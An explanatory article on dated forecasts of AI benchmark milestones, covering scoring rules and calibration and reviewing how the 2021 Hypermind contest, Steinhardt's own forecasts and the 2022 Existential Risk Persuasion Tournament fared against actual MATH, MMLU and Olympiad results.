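# Dated forecasts of AI benchmark milestones and what their misses imply

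## What a dated benchmark forecast is and how it is scored

A dated benchmark forecast gives the probability that an AI system will reach a given score on a given test by a given date. Researchers have commissioned such forecasts from professional forecasters, tournaments have gathered them from experts, and people who disagree about where AI is heading have bet money on them. Their appeal is that they can be checked on a known date, whereas arguments about whether AI is advancing quickly, or will ever match human intelligence, can run for years without either side having to concede anything.

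### The parts of a forecast

"AI will soon master mathematics" is a poorly written forecast because it has no deadline and doesn't define "master". Two people could look at the same system in the same year and disagree about whether the forecast had come true. A better version would be: "I give a 30% probability that by 31 December 2024 some AI system will have solved at least 80% of the test problems in MATH, with one answer per problem and no calculator, as reported in a public paper."

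This version has five parts. The benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, is MATH, a collection of competition problems. The threshold is 80% and the deadline is the last day of 2024. The credence, the probability the forecaster gives the statement, is 30%. The words about answers, calculators and papers form the resolution rule, which sets in advance how someone will judge the outcome.

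People tend to neglect a forecast's resolution rule, and a vague rule can leave the forecast undecided even when nobody disputes the facts. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, published two very different scores for an OpenAI model on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small game-like worlds whose rules the player has to discover. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with a harness (the software around a model in a test) that let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. With the first harness, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed. A forecast of "at least 90% by the end of September 2026" would have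 been right only under the second harness. The foundation now reports results for both, so a forecaster has to say which harness counts.

### Three forms and how to convert them

The MATH example gives one probability for one threshold and one deadline. A forecaster can instead fix the date and spread probability over the scores systems might reach by then, or fix the score and spread probability over the dates when a system might first reach it.

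These are views of the same set of beliefs, provided that the record counts the best score published so far, which can rise but never fall. Write S(t) for the best score by day t, and T(s) for the first day on which the best score is at least s. If the best score on day t is at least s, then the first day at that level came no later than t, and the reverse also holds. So

P(T(s) ≤ t) = P(S(t) ≥ s).

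Suppose a forecaster's distribution for the end of 2024 puts 50% on a best score of at least 60, 30% on at least 80 and 10% on at least 90. The single-threshold forecast for 80 is then 30%. If the same person's distributions for the end of 2025 and the end of 2026 put 55% and 75% on at least 80, these three probabilities are points on a distribution over the date when the best score first reaches 80. The median date falls in 2025, and the remaining 25% is the probability that the score reaches 80 after 2026 or never.

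A distribution over scores on one day converts to only one point of the distribution over dates, and a single probability, such as 30%, is not enough to recover either distribution. To fill in the rest, the forecaster needs a view about the speed of progress.

Forecasts of general AI milestones are usually dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) recall that one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put 50% on a "Superhuman AI Researcher" before 2029. By November 2026, they all thought it was likely to arrive in 2027. The milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. Judging what a company would prefer would be much harder than reading a score off a leaderboard.

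### The Brier score and the log score

Once the deadline has passed, a scoring rule turns the credence and the outcome into a number. Let p be the credence, and let y be 1 if a system reached the threshold in time and 0 if none did. The two usual rules are:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Log score = ln p if y = 1, and ln(1 − p) if y = 0

The Brier score runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible one, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The log score is never above zero, and higher is better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, put a minus sign in front of the logarithm, so lower is better in their version, but forecasts rank the same. They trace the Brier score to a 1950 paper by Brier, who wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by being dishonest, and the log score to Good in 1952. Among public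 forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score.

The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave probabilities of roughly 8% and 16% in their bet on whether an AI would win Mathematical Olympiad gold.

| Rule and outcome | Forecaster at 8% | Forecaster at 16% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, threshold not reached | 0.0064 | 0.0256 |
| Brier, threshold reached | 0.8464 | 0.7056 |
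| Log, threshold not reached | −0.083 | −0.174 |
| Log, threshold reached | −2.526 | −1.833 |

If no system reaches the threshold, the forecaster at 8% does slightly better. If one does, the forecaster at 16% does better by about seven times that margin, though their score of 0.71 is still far worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would have received. The gap between the two log scores in that case is ln 2, because one forecaster gave the event twice the probability that the other did. In base 2, the gap would be exactly one bit. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, considers it an advantage of the log score over other scoring rules that it can be read directly in units of information.

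Over many such questions, the forecaster at 16% wins on the Brier score if the events happen more than 12% of the time, and on the log score if they happen more than 11.6% of the time. At a frequency of 11.8%, that forecaster would therefore win on the log score but lose on the Brier score. Waghmare and Ziegel report the general result that different rules in this family can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

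The Brier and logarithmic rules differ much more at extreme probabilities, because the logarithmic rule is more sensitive at small probabilities, as *Scoring Rules* notes. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.998, while their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecaster who said 0% gets a Brier score of 1 and a log score of minus infinity. This matters for benchmark forecasts because the outcomes people argue about afterwards are often ones that somebody had considered almost impossible.

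Both rules reward honesty, in the sense that forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but announces p. The expected Brier score, by the forecaster's own lights, is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right. The second is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when p equals q. Someone who believes 16% and announces 8% expects a score of 0.141 instead of 0.134. The difference is small here, but any departure from the true belief worsens the expected score. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper, and the log score has it too.

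Plausible alternative scoring rules don't give forecasters a reason to report exactly what they believe. In *Proper Scoring Rules*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2026) gives the example of absolute error, the distance between p and y. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes 16% expects a penalty of 0.27 for saying 16% and only 0.16 for saying 0%, so the rule rewards understating the probability. Counting how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50% is not much better. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that this method cannot distinguish between forecasts on the same side of 50%, so it would treat 8% and 16% as the same.

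A forecast that gives a whole distribution over scores can be scored with the continuous ranked probability score. Each possible threshold gives a yes-or-no forecast with its own Brier score, and the continuous ranked probability score adds these up over all thresholds. If a forecaster put 90% on a best score below 40 and the outcome was 50, every threshold between 40 and 50 contributes a Brier score of at least 0.81, so the total penalty is at least 8.1, measured in points on the benchmark.

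### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 80% of the events they give an 80% chance happen. Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, so a single forecast cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated, and a handful provides very little evidence of calibration.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still tell readers little. Suppose that 40 of 100 benchmark thresholds are reached by their forecast dates. A forecaster who says 40% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which thresholds will be reached. Another says 70% for half the thresholds, of which 35 are reached, and 10% for the other half, of which 5 are. This second forecaster is equally well calibrated but much more useful, and has a lower (better) average Brier score, 0.15 compared with 0.24.

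Statisticians call the missing quality sharpness, and *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes proper scoring rules as assessing calibration and sharpness together. Weather forecasters can use climatology, the long-run record for a place and season, as an uninformative baseline. AI forecasters have no equivalent, because a benchmark may be only a year old when somebody asks about it, and the pace of progress on earlier benchmarks may not carry over. Even a forecaster who always states the base rate therefore has to guess what it is.

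### Misses in two directions

A miss is an outcome to which the forecaster gave a low probability. In a shortfall, no system reaches the threshold by the deadline although the forecaster expected one to, perhaps with 90% probability. In an early arrival, a system reaches the threshold sooner than the forecaster expected, perhaps by a deadline to which they gave only 10%. The Brier score is 0.81 in both examples. An average score therefore measures how inaccurate a forecaster was, but one has to look at the individual misses to see whether they overestimated or underestimated the pace of progress.

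Even a calibrated forecaster will miss sometimes. Events that the forecaster gives an 8% chance should happen about once in every twelve or thirteen tries. If they never happen, the forecaster's probabilities are probably too high.

An early arrival is known on the day a system reaches the threshold, while a shortfall is not final until the deadline. Early arrivals therefore tend to be counted first, and anyone who tallies a list of forecasts before all the deadlines have passed may conclude that forecasters were more cautious than the full record will show.

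### The new-methods claim

People often cite misses of both kinds in a larger dispute over whether scaling and refining current methods will produce general intelligence. The new-methods claim is that it will not. Current methods are mainly large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next and then receive further training. Scaling means giving them more data and computing power. The claim has had wide support among researchers. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, cites a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76% of 475 researchers thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling current approaches would achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey predates the advances of 2026, and opinion may have changed since.

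The claim's best-known holders disagree about what is missing. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks it is explicit symbols, and that systems should combine neural networks with the ability to build and manipulate symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) writes that he had campaigned for this for nearly a decade and felt vindicated when OpenAI's model appeared to construct symbolic models while solving ARC-AGI-3. He added that the key unknown was how robust the ability is, and that success on the benchmark does not prove AGI.

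Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, argues that current AI lacks an understanding of the physical world. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers language models useful but not a route to real intelligence, and that he left Meta to build "world models" that learn how things behave. In a Seoul talk covered in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (ifeng [凤凰网], 2026), he said that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, while no fully self-driving car exists. He also granted that language models excel at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. High scores on a mathematics benchmark therefore don't contradict his view.

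*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that François Chollet, the creator of the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for. By this definition, a system could outperform an educated adult on tasks that draw on knowledge and still have little intelligence. Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (2026) revived Chollet's 2024 complaint that OpenAI had set AGI back by five to ten years through the industry's fixation on language models. Chollet's view has since shifted. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), he responded to Astra's results by saying that progress was twice as fast as predicted and bringing his AGI forecast forward.

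None of these positions implies that general intelligence is far away. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* makes this point with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the expected wait for the next advance is about as long as the time since the last comparable one. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is nine years old, which suggests a median wait of nine years for something equally important and a 25% chance of it within three. For an advance on the scale of deep learning, which is sixteen years old by the same count, the 25% point comes at about five years. A rule fitted to one or two past events is weak evidence for any particular date, but even without it, a person can accept that new methods are necessary and still expect them soon.

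Like "AI will soon master mathematics", the new-methods claim has no benchmark, threshold or deadline. A benchmark result can count against it only if someone who holds it has said which tasks current methods will fail at, and for how long. Marcus did this at the end of 2024 in a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage on ten specified tasks.

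## The MATH and MMLU forecasts commissioned in 2021

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict AI progress on four benchmarks in a contest that opened in August 2021 on Hypermind, a crowd-forecasting platform. For each benchmark, participants gave a probability distribution over the best score that any AI system would have achieved by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, with more of the money assigned to later dates, and it was paid out according to a proper scoring rule. Forecasters had little reason to share their arguments because they were competing for a fixed pot.

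Two of the four benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, test language models. The third, Something Something v2, tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in a video. The fourth, adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10, measures how often a system still labels small images correctly after someone has altered them slightly to fool it.

### What MATH and MMLU test

MATH consists of problems from competitions for strong high school students. The system has to produce each answer itself rather than pick from a list. Computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90%, and a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad scored about 90%. The best model in early 2021 scored 6.9%.

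Steinhardt's group had helped to build the MATH benchmark, and at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do. Clark (2021) covered it in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 240* under the headline "The unbeatable MATH benchmark". The benchmark's creators found that accuracy rose very slowly as models got larger. The AI blog Planned Obsolescence quotes their conclusion that, if this continued, "we will need algorithmic improvements, rather than just scale". This is a narrower, testable version of the claim that new methods are needed.

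MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, with questions from high school, college and professional exams. Guessing gives a score of about 25%. When the benchmark appeared in September 2020, most models scored close to that, while OpenAI's GPT-3 reached 44%. Its creators estimated expert performance at 89.8%, roughly the score of a person who matches the 95th percentile of human test takers in every subject.

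The Hypermind crowd expected MATH scores to climb from 7% to 52% by June 2025. This surprised Steinhardt, who wasn't sure his own range would have reached 50%. He deferred to the forecasters, but found the prediction "wild" and wanted to know how they had arrived at it.

### The first year

| Benchmark | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Best score by that date |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
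| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% |

MATH nearly reached the crowd's 2025 figure in the first year. Both MATH and MMLU finished above the crowd's 90% intervals, the ranges that should contain the outcome nine times out of ten. The video benchmark finished slightly ahead of the forecast. Only adversarial CIFAR-10 fell short, and the miss was mild because forecasters had given scores in that region a reasonable amount of probability. Steinhardt still found the results somewhat worrying, because resistance to tampering is a safety property and it was improving more slowly than expected while capabilities were improving faster. However, one benchmark in one year is weak evidence that safety is generally lagging in this way.

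If the forecasters' 90% intervals had been calibrated and the four outcomes independent, two or more outcomes would have fallen outside their intervals about 5% of the time. But the outcomes were not independent, since better language models raise scores on both MATH and MMLU. If the MATH and MMLU forecasts always missed together, the chance would be about 11%. The number of misses is therefore not strong evidence against the forecasters. The size of the misses reflects worse on them, because according to Planned Obsolescence they had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would exceed even 20% on MATH.

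The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model trained further on mathematical and scientific text. Google published the result on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline, apparently by coincidence. The record before Minerva was about 7%. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high.

A good forecast in 2021 might therefore have had two peaks, one near the existing score in case nobody made a serious attempt and one much higher in case somebody did. Hypermind's interface did not allow this. It also capped the width of the distributions on some questions, which made the crowd look more confident than it was. Eli Lifland, a participant, complained about the cap when entering his forecasts. But he later estimated a 90% chance that the MATH result would still have exceeded his 95th percentile if he could have drawn any distribution. For MMLU, he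 gave a 40% chance that a better interface would have brought the result inside his interval.

The forecasters may also not have tried very hard. The 60 to 70 participants received an average of about $20 per benchmark per date. Steinhardt later said that the forecasters he got did not seem very good at AI questions, or were not putting in much effort. The contest appears to have been open to anyone, although Planned Obsolescence calls the participants superforecasters.

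Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record and an interest in AI, to predict the MATH score in 2026. Its members received a high hourly rate and used a tool that accepted any distribution, so neither low pay nor a restrictive tool explains their error. The 50.3% result was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast, which means they gave a higher score by 2026 roughly a 25% chance. Their probability of reaching that score by June 2022 must have been lower, and Steinhardt presumed it was much lower.

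One reader of the results suggested that forecasters could have done better in 2021 by looking at how quickly scores had risen on other new benchmarks. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting missing words, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication. Researchers had also tried very few models on MATH, so a low first score was weak evidence of what a determined attempt could achieve. The reader argued that forecasters should have given even a score of 80% by June 2022 more than a 5% chance. The reader admitted to making this argument with hindsight, and a single fast-moving benchmark does not establish a base rate. It is still a reason to use wide distributions when forecasting scores on any test that few people have attempted.

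Minerva's results showed that MATH's creators were right to predict that size alone would not be enough. Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, broke Minerva's performance into parts. Making the model almost nine times larger added 7 percentage points, while sampling many solutions to each problem and taking the most common answer added almost 17. Minerva also wrote out its reasoning before answering, and its training data kept the mathematical notation that earlier data collections had often thrown away. But the other improvements were fairly simple additions to a language model, and they arrived within sixteen months.

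The result quickly changed some people's expectations. One of the people behind a 2022 bet on AI milestones that included 90% on MATH said they had "updated significantly".

### Building a forecast from sources of improvement

Steinhardt had encouraged machine learning researchers to register forecasts for the following year, and in July 2022 he registered his own. He and his research group spent an hour listing considerations, looking up figures and revising their estimates. They estimated the June 2023 result for MATH in several ways.

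Steinhardt's most detailed approach was to list ways to improve on Minerva and roughly estimate the gain from each. Some estimates came from published results. For example, the smaller version of Minerva produced at least one correct solution in 256 attempts on at least 68% of problems, 25 points more than it scored by majority vote. A perfect method for picking the correct attempt would therefore add at least 25 points, and Steinhardt could easily imagine a gain of 8 points from an imperfect one.

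Steinhardt based another estimate on the finding, from DeepMind's Chinchilla model, that developers had been making models too large for the amount of training text. A better-balanced model performed about as well as a model of Minerva's type four times its size. Since a ninefold increase in size had been worth 7 points, he estimated that this improvement was worth about 4 points.

He did not simply add up the improvements, because some might not happen. If Google or another large organisation made a serious attempt, he expected a median gain of 21 points, with a 25% chance of less than 14 and a 20% chance of more than 28. That put the median score at 71%.

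He then checked this against the trend. If MATH scores kept rising at their pace since March 2021, they would reach about 85% by June 2023. Progress on other benchmarks had usually been fast at first and then slowed, so he assumed 60% of the earlier pace and again got 71%. He already had the first estimate when he guessed the 60%, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Steinhardt's third approach was to estimate the chance that nobody would publish a relevant result. Leading language models had been appearing at about 1.7 a year. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of none in a given year is e^(−1.7), or about 18%. The same calculation gave 33% for papers aimed specifically at mathematics. If the two were independent, the chance of neither would be 6%. Steinhardt raised this to 12%, because a year without one was likely to be a year without the other, and because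 the makers of a new model might not test it on MATH.

His combined forecast had a median of 71%, and he raised it to 73% after seeing that the Metaculus crowd was at 74%. His final forecast gave a 10% chance of a score below 55% and a 10% chance of one above 90%. The Hypermind median at the time was 64.1%.

### The second year

By 30 June 2023, the best eligible score on MATH was 69.6%, from a version of GPT-4 given further training on mathematics. The best on MMLU was GPT-4's 86.4%. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he had been slightly too high on MATH and slightly too low on MMLU. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts from the same day were similar, and he judged them a little better than his own.

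Hypermind did well on MATH, where its distribution was narrower than Steinhardt's and still contained the result. On MMLU it missed badly again. Its median in July 2022 was 72.5%, which Steinhardt had publicly said looked too low. Chinchilla held the record at 67.5%, but Minerva was 20 points better on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up a third of the test. Combining the strengths of the two models would give 74.2% without any new ideas. The Hypermind forecasters had another month to update before their question closed, but the outcome was still far outside their distribution. Some of their forecasts may have been old and unrevised. One participant also suspected that less informed forecasters were drawn towards the current record because Hypermind displayed it.

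Because Steinhardt had published his reasoning, he could check whether he had been right for the right reasons. The table compares his estimates for MATH, in percentage points, with his later guesses about where the improvement came from.

| Source of improvement | Estimate in July 2022 | Contribution by June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing better among sampled answers | 8, possibly 25 | None that counted |
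| More training on mathematics | About 5 | −1 |
| Better balance of model size and data | 4, if it happened | 4 |
| Larger model | About 2, if it happened | 5 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | 8 |
| More general training data | Not listed | 2 |

Most of the items on his list occurred, some in a different form. He had expected changes in prompting to improve reasoning. Afterwards, his best guess was that the improvement came from training GPT-4 on step-by-step solutions that had reached the right answer. The researchers had done this only to make the format consistent. He had not considered that a new model might be worse than Minerva in some respect, but GPT-4's extra mathematical training used much less text than Minerva's. A better way of choosing among answers appeared in the same paper and added about 10 points, but it did not count because it relied on training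 data that the contest's rules excluded.

So the forecast contained several errors, but they partly cancelled out and the result was close to the median. The right-hand column is also uncertain, since OpenAI had published little about how it trained GPT-4, and the contributions Steinhardt listed add up to 18 points when the score had risen by 19. But the method did give him separate beliefs to correct. He concluded that next time he should allow for better data and for steps backwards, and leave more room for "other".

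He also changed his mind about experts. In 2022, based on his own expectations and conversations with colleagues, he thought most machine learning researchers would have done even worse than the Hypermind crowd. By 2023, the experts who had made formal forecasts, including those in a 2022 tournament that covered the same benchmarks, looked better than the generalists. Steinhardt attributed part of the difference to selection, since people who volunteer forecasts may be better at them, and part to effort, since people think harder about a forecast they have to submit than about a casual remark. His own success, he noted, rested on two questions, both of which depended heavily on what GPT-4 could do.

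### Whether a calculator counts

In August 2023 a paper reported 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. The result came too late for the 2023 deadline but mattered for the 2024 one, because if it counted, it raised the record by almost 15 points.

Commenters on Steinhardt's second-year results disagreed about whether results obtained with calculators or scripts counted. One, who seems to have helped build MATH, said they did not. Another found nothing in the wording of the Metaculus question that excluded them. The restriction came from an early 2022 comment under a different Metaculus question, Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021).

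The argument for the restriction was that code changes what the benchmark measures. Many of the problems come from competitions that ban calculators, and a short script can solve some of them by trying a thousand possible answers until one works, which takes little mathematical insight. The people whose scores served as the human comparison had also worked without calculators. The commenter did not object to calculators on MMLU, since many of the exams it draws from allow them.

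On the other side, a reader argued that what matters is what AI systems can do, and that nobody will be able to stop them from using tools. The reader also doubted that a line could be drawn between a model and a calculator, since both run on the same hardware and a model could in theory contain a calculator of its own. The reply was that exams ban calculators without banning mental arithmetic.

Both positions are reasonable, but they define different questions, and the forecasters needed to know in advance which one they were answering. The contest's rules allowed a model to use "scratch space" before answering and allowed its developers to train it on anything except the test problems. They did not mention calculators, and they left ambiguous cases to Steinhardt's judgement. Steinhardt's own forecast had listed calculators as a possible source of improvement and gave about a 50% chance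 that somebody would try one if a large company worked on mathematics that year. He was therefore forecasting as if tools were allowed, while at least one other person closely involved with the benchmark believed they were not.

### The 2024 and 2025 questions

Metaculus ran copies of the Hypermind questions that were supposed to resolve the same way. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) closed to new forecasts on 29 June 2025 and remained unresolved after that, as did Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022). Without an official ruling, the outcomes have to come from other evidence.

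MATH scores beat the forecast again in 2024. The Hypermind crowd had originally predicted 31% for June 2024, and the best score by then was at least the 69.6% reached a year earlier. For 2025, a better figure comes from Barnett's question, which resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, had reached about 95% the previous September. The crowd's original forecast for June 2025 was 52%, with a range of roughly 40% to 60% that the interface may have narrowed. Steinhardt had thought that 80% by 2028 would fit the crowd's trend, and models passed that level about four years early. The calculator dispute no longer made much difference, because scores were this high even under the stricter rule.

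Metaculus forecasters in July 2022, who had seen Minerva, came much closer. Their medians for June 2025 were 88% on MATH and 93% on MMLU. The MATH forecast was too low by at least 7 points. The MMLU forecast may have been slightly too high. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists 91.8% for o1 and 90.8% for GPT-4.5, both released before the deadline. Some of this accuracy comes from the scale, because a score can exceed a 93% forecast by at most 7 points, however fast AI is improving.

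Both benchmarks are now saturated. On MMLU, even GPT-5, which appeared after the deadline, scored only 92.5%, less than a point above o1.

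## The 2022 tournament of superforecasters and experts

Steinhardt's view that experts forecast AI better than generalists drew partly on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 169 people answered questions about threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, its researchers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds, and whether people who forecast the next few years well hold distinctive views about the far future.

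### Two kinds of forecaster

About half of the participants were superforecasters, generalists with a strong measured record of forecasting accuracy. They had built most of that record on short-run questions in earlier tournaments, such as the one IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The other half were specialists, typically from universities, research labs or think tanks.

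Participants first made forecasts alone and then discussed the questions in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Each group of superforecasters then merged with a group of experts, debated the questions again and submitted new individual forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that people typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. FRI rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The Hypermind contest had given its forecasters little reason to share what they knew.

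Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views. The researchers suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future, where they would not soon be proved wrong.

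*The Returns to Science* counts 59 questions in the tournament, while FRI now counts 172. FRI probably treats each date as a separate question, since many questions asked about several years. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 had resolved. They covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

Participants could revise their forecasts until 31 October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Minerva had raised the MATH record to 50.3% four months earlier, so participants could have taken into account the result that surprised the Hypermind forecasters. ChatGPT was released a month after the tournament closed.

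### The AI results

FRI reports the probabilities that each group gave to the actual results on three language benchmarks (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. QuALITY consists of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
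| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The figures for the three benchmarks are presumably the probability of a score at least as high as the one achieved, since a forecaster would give any exact score only a tiny probability. Over many independent questions, a calibrated forecaster's figures would be spread evenly between 0% and 100% and average about 50%. Both groups' figures averaged well below that, so both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more.

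On this reading, the errors on the three benchmarks were milder than the Hypermind crowd's. The experts' 43.5% on QuALITY puts the outcome near the middle of their forecast. Even the superforecasters' 7.2% on MMLU puts the outcome just inside a 90% interval, which leaves out 5% at each end. However, a group whose members disagree widely can have a wide range even if most of its members had narrow ones, so individual superforecasters may have been much more surprised than the group figure suggests.

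These percentages are also a poor way to rank forecasters, because anyone who guesses high does well. Someone who predicted a perfect score on every benchmark would have given each outcome a probability of 100% by this measure. The percentages show the direction of the errors, but a proper scoring rule would also penalise forecasts that were too high.

The Olympiad result is easier to score, because "gold by 2025" is a yes-or-no statement. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. In base 2, the experts' advantage on the log score is

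log₂(0.086 / 0.023) = log₂(3.74) ≈ 1.9 bits.

Both groups did badly in absolute terms. The experts lost 3.5 bits and the superforecasters 5.4, while a 50% forecast would have lost one. But the experts risked little by being more cautious about ruling the event out. If no system had won gold by the end of 2025, they would have lost only 0.1 bits more than the superforecasters. The superforecasters would need that advantage on about twenty questions to make up for this one.

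A likelihood ratio of 3.74 is moderate evidence. Someone who had considered the two forecasts equally credible would now put about 79% on the experts' and 21% on the superforecasters'. The calculation slightly overstates the experts' advantage, because the question asked for the year of the first gold medal and 2025 became the relevant deadline only when a system succeeded. The superforecasters were also more sceptical about earlier years, and were right that no AI would win gold by the end of 2024. But the experts had given a gold medal by then a probability of at most 8.6%, so the superforecasters could have gained no more than 0.13 bits on a separate question about 2024.

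### Expertise or enthusiasm

The experts' advantage did not carry over to climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million respectively.

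The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate technology. The AI and climate experts were mostly different people, since FRI compares specialists on questions within their own field. But a field may attract people who expect it to advance quickly, and working in it may make them more hopeful. If so, some of the AI experts' success came from optimism that happened to suit a fast-moving field.

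Specialist knowledge may still have helped. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) examines forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Whether expertise helps can therefore depend on the subject, even within international politics.

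Progress was faster than expected on all four AI questions, so the outcomes do not show whether the experts knew more or were just more enthusiastic about AI. More recent forecasts have the same problem. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most, while experts had underestimated it less. This makes the XPT result look less like an accident of four questions, but a period in which AI progressed more slowly than expected would be a better test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also cites the Hypermind contest as one where superforecasters were furthest off, though its participants do not seem to have been selected for their forecasting records.

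### Accuracy across all subjects

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across the 38 resolved questions. FRI reports the differences in standard deviations, which measure the typical spread of forecasters' scores. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was not statistically significant. It was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles if the scores follow a bell curve. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

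Scores of this kind are useful because questions differ in difficulty. Almost everyone gets a Brier score near zero on a question about a very unlikely event, while even good forecasters may score 0.3 on a harder question. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), written by a team that took part in another forecasting competition, corrects for this by rescaling the Brier scores for each question on each day to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. A forecaster's result then depends on how they did compared with others on the same question.

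A relative score hides errors that everybody makes. If all the participants had underestimated AI by the same amount, the gap between the groups would have been zero, so the groups could be "equally accurate" and both be badly wrong about AI. The AI outcomes in the table are only four of the 38, so even a clear advantage for one group on them would have a small effect on the total, and the climate questions favored the other group.

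Combining forecasts improved accuracy far more than being a superforecaster or an expert did. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move a typical forecaster to about the 84th percentile. The median helps because overestimates and underestimates offset each other, but it cannot correct an error that most people share, and most participants' forecasts of AI progress were too low.

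### Why simple rules did well

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The median forecast did better, with weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. FRI attributes this to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or slow-moving quantities, whose trends persisted.

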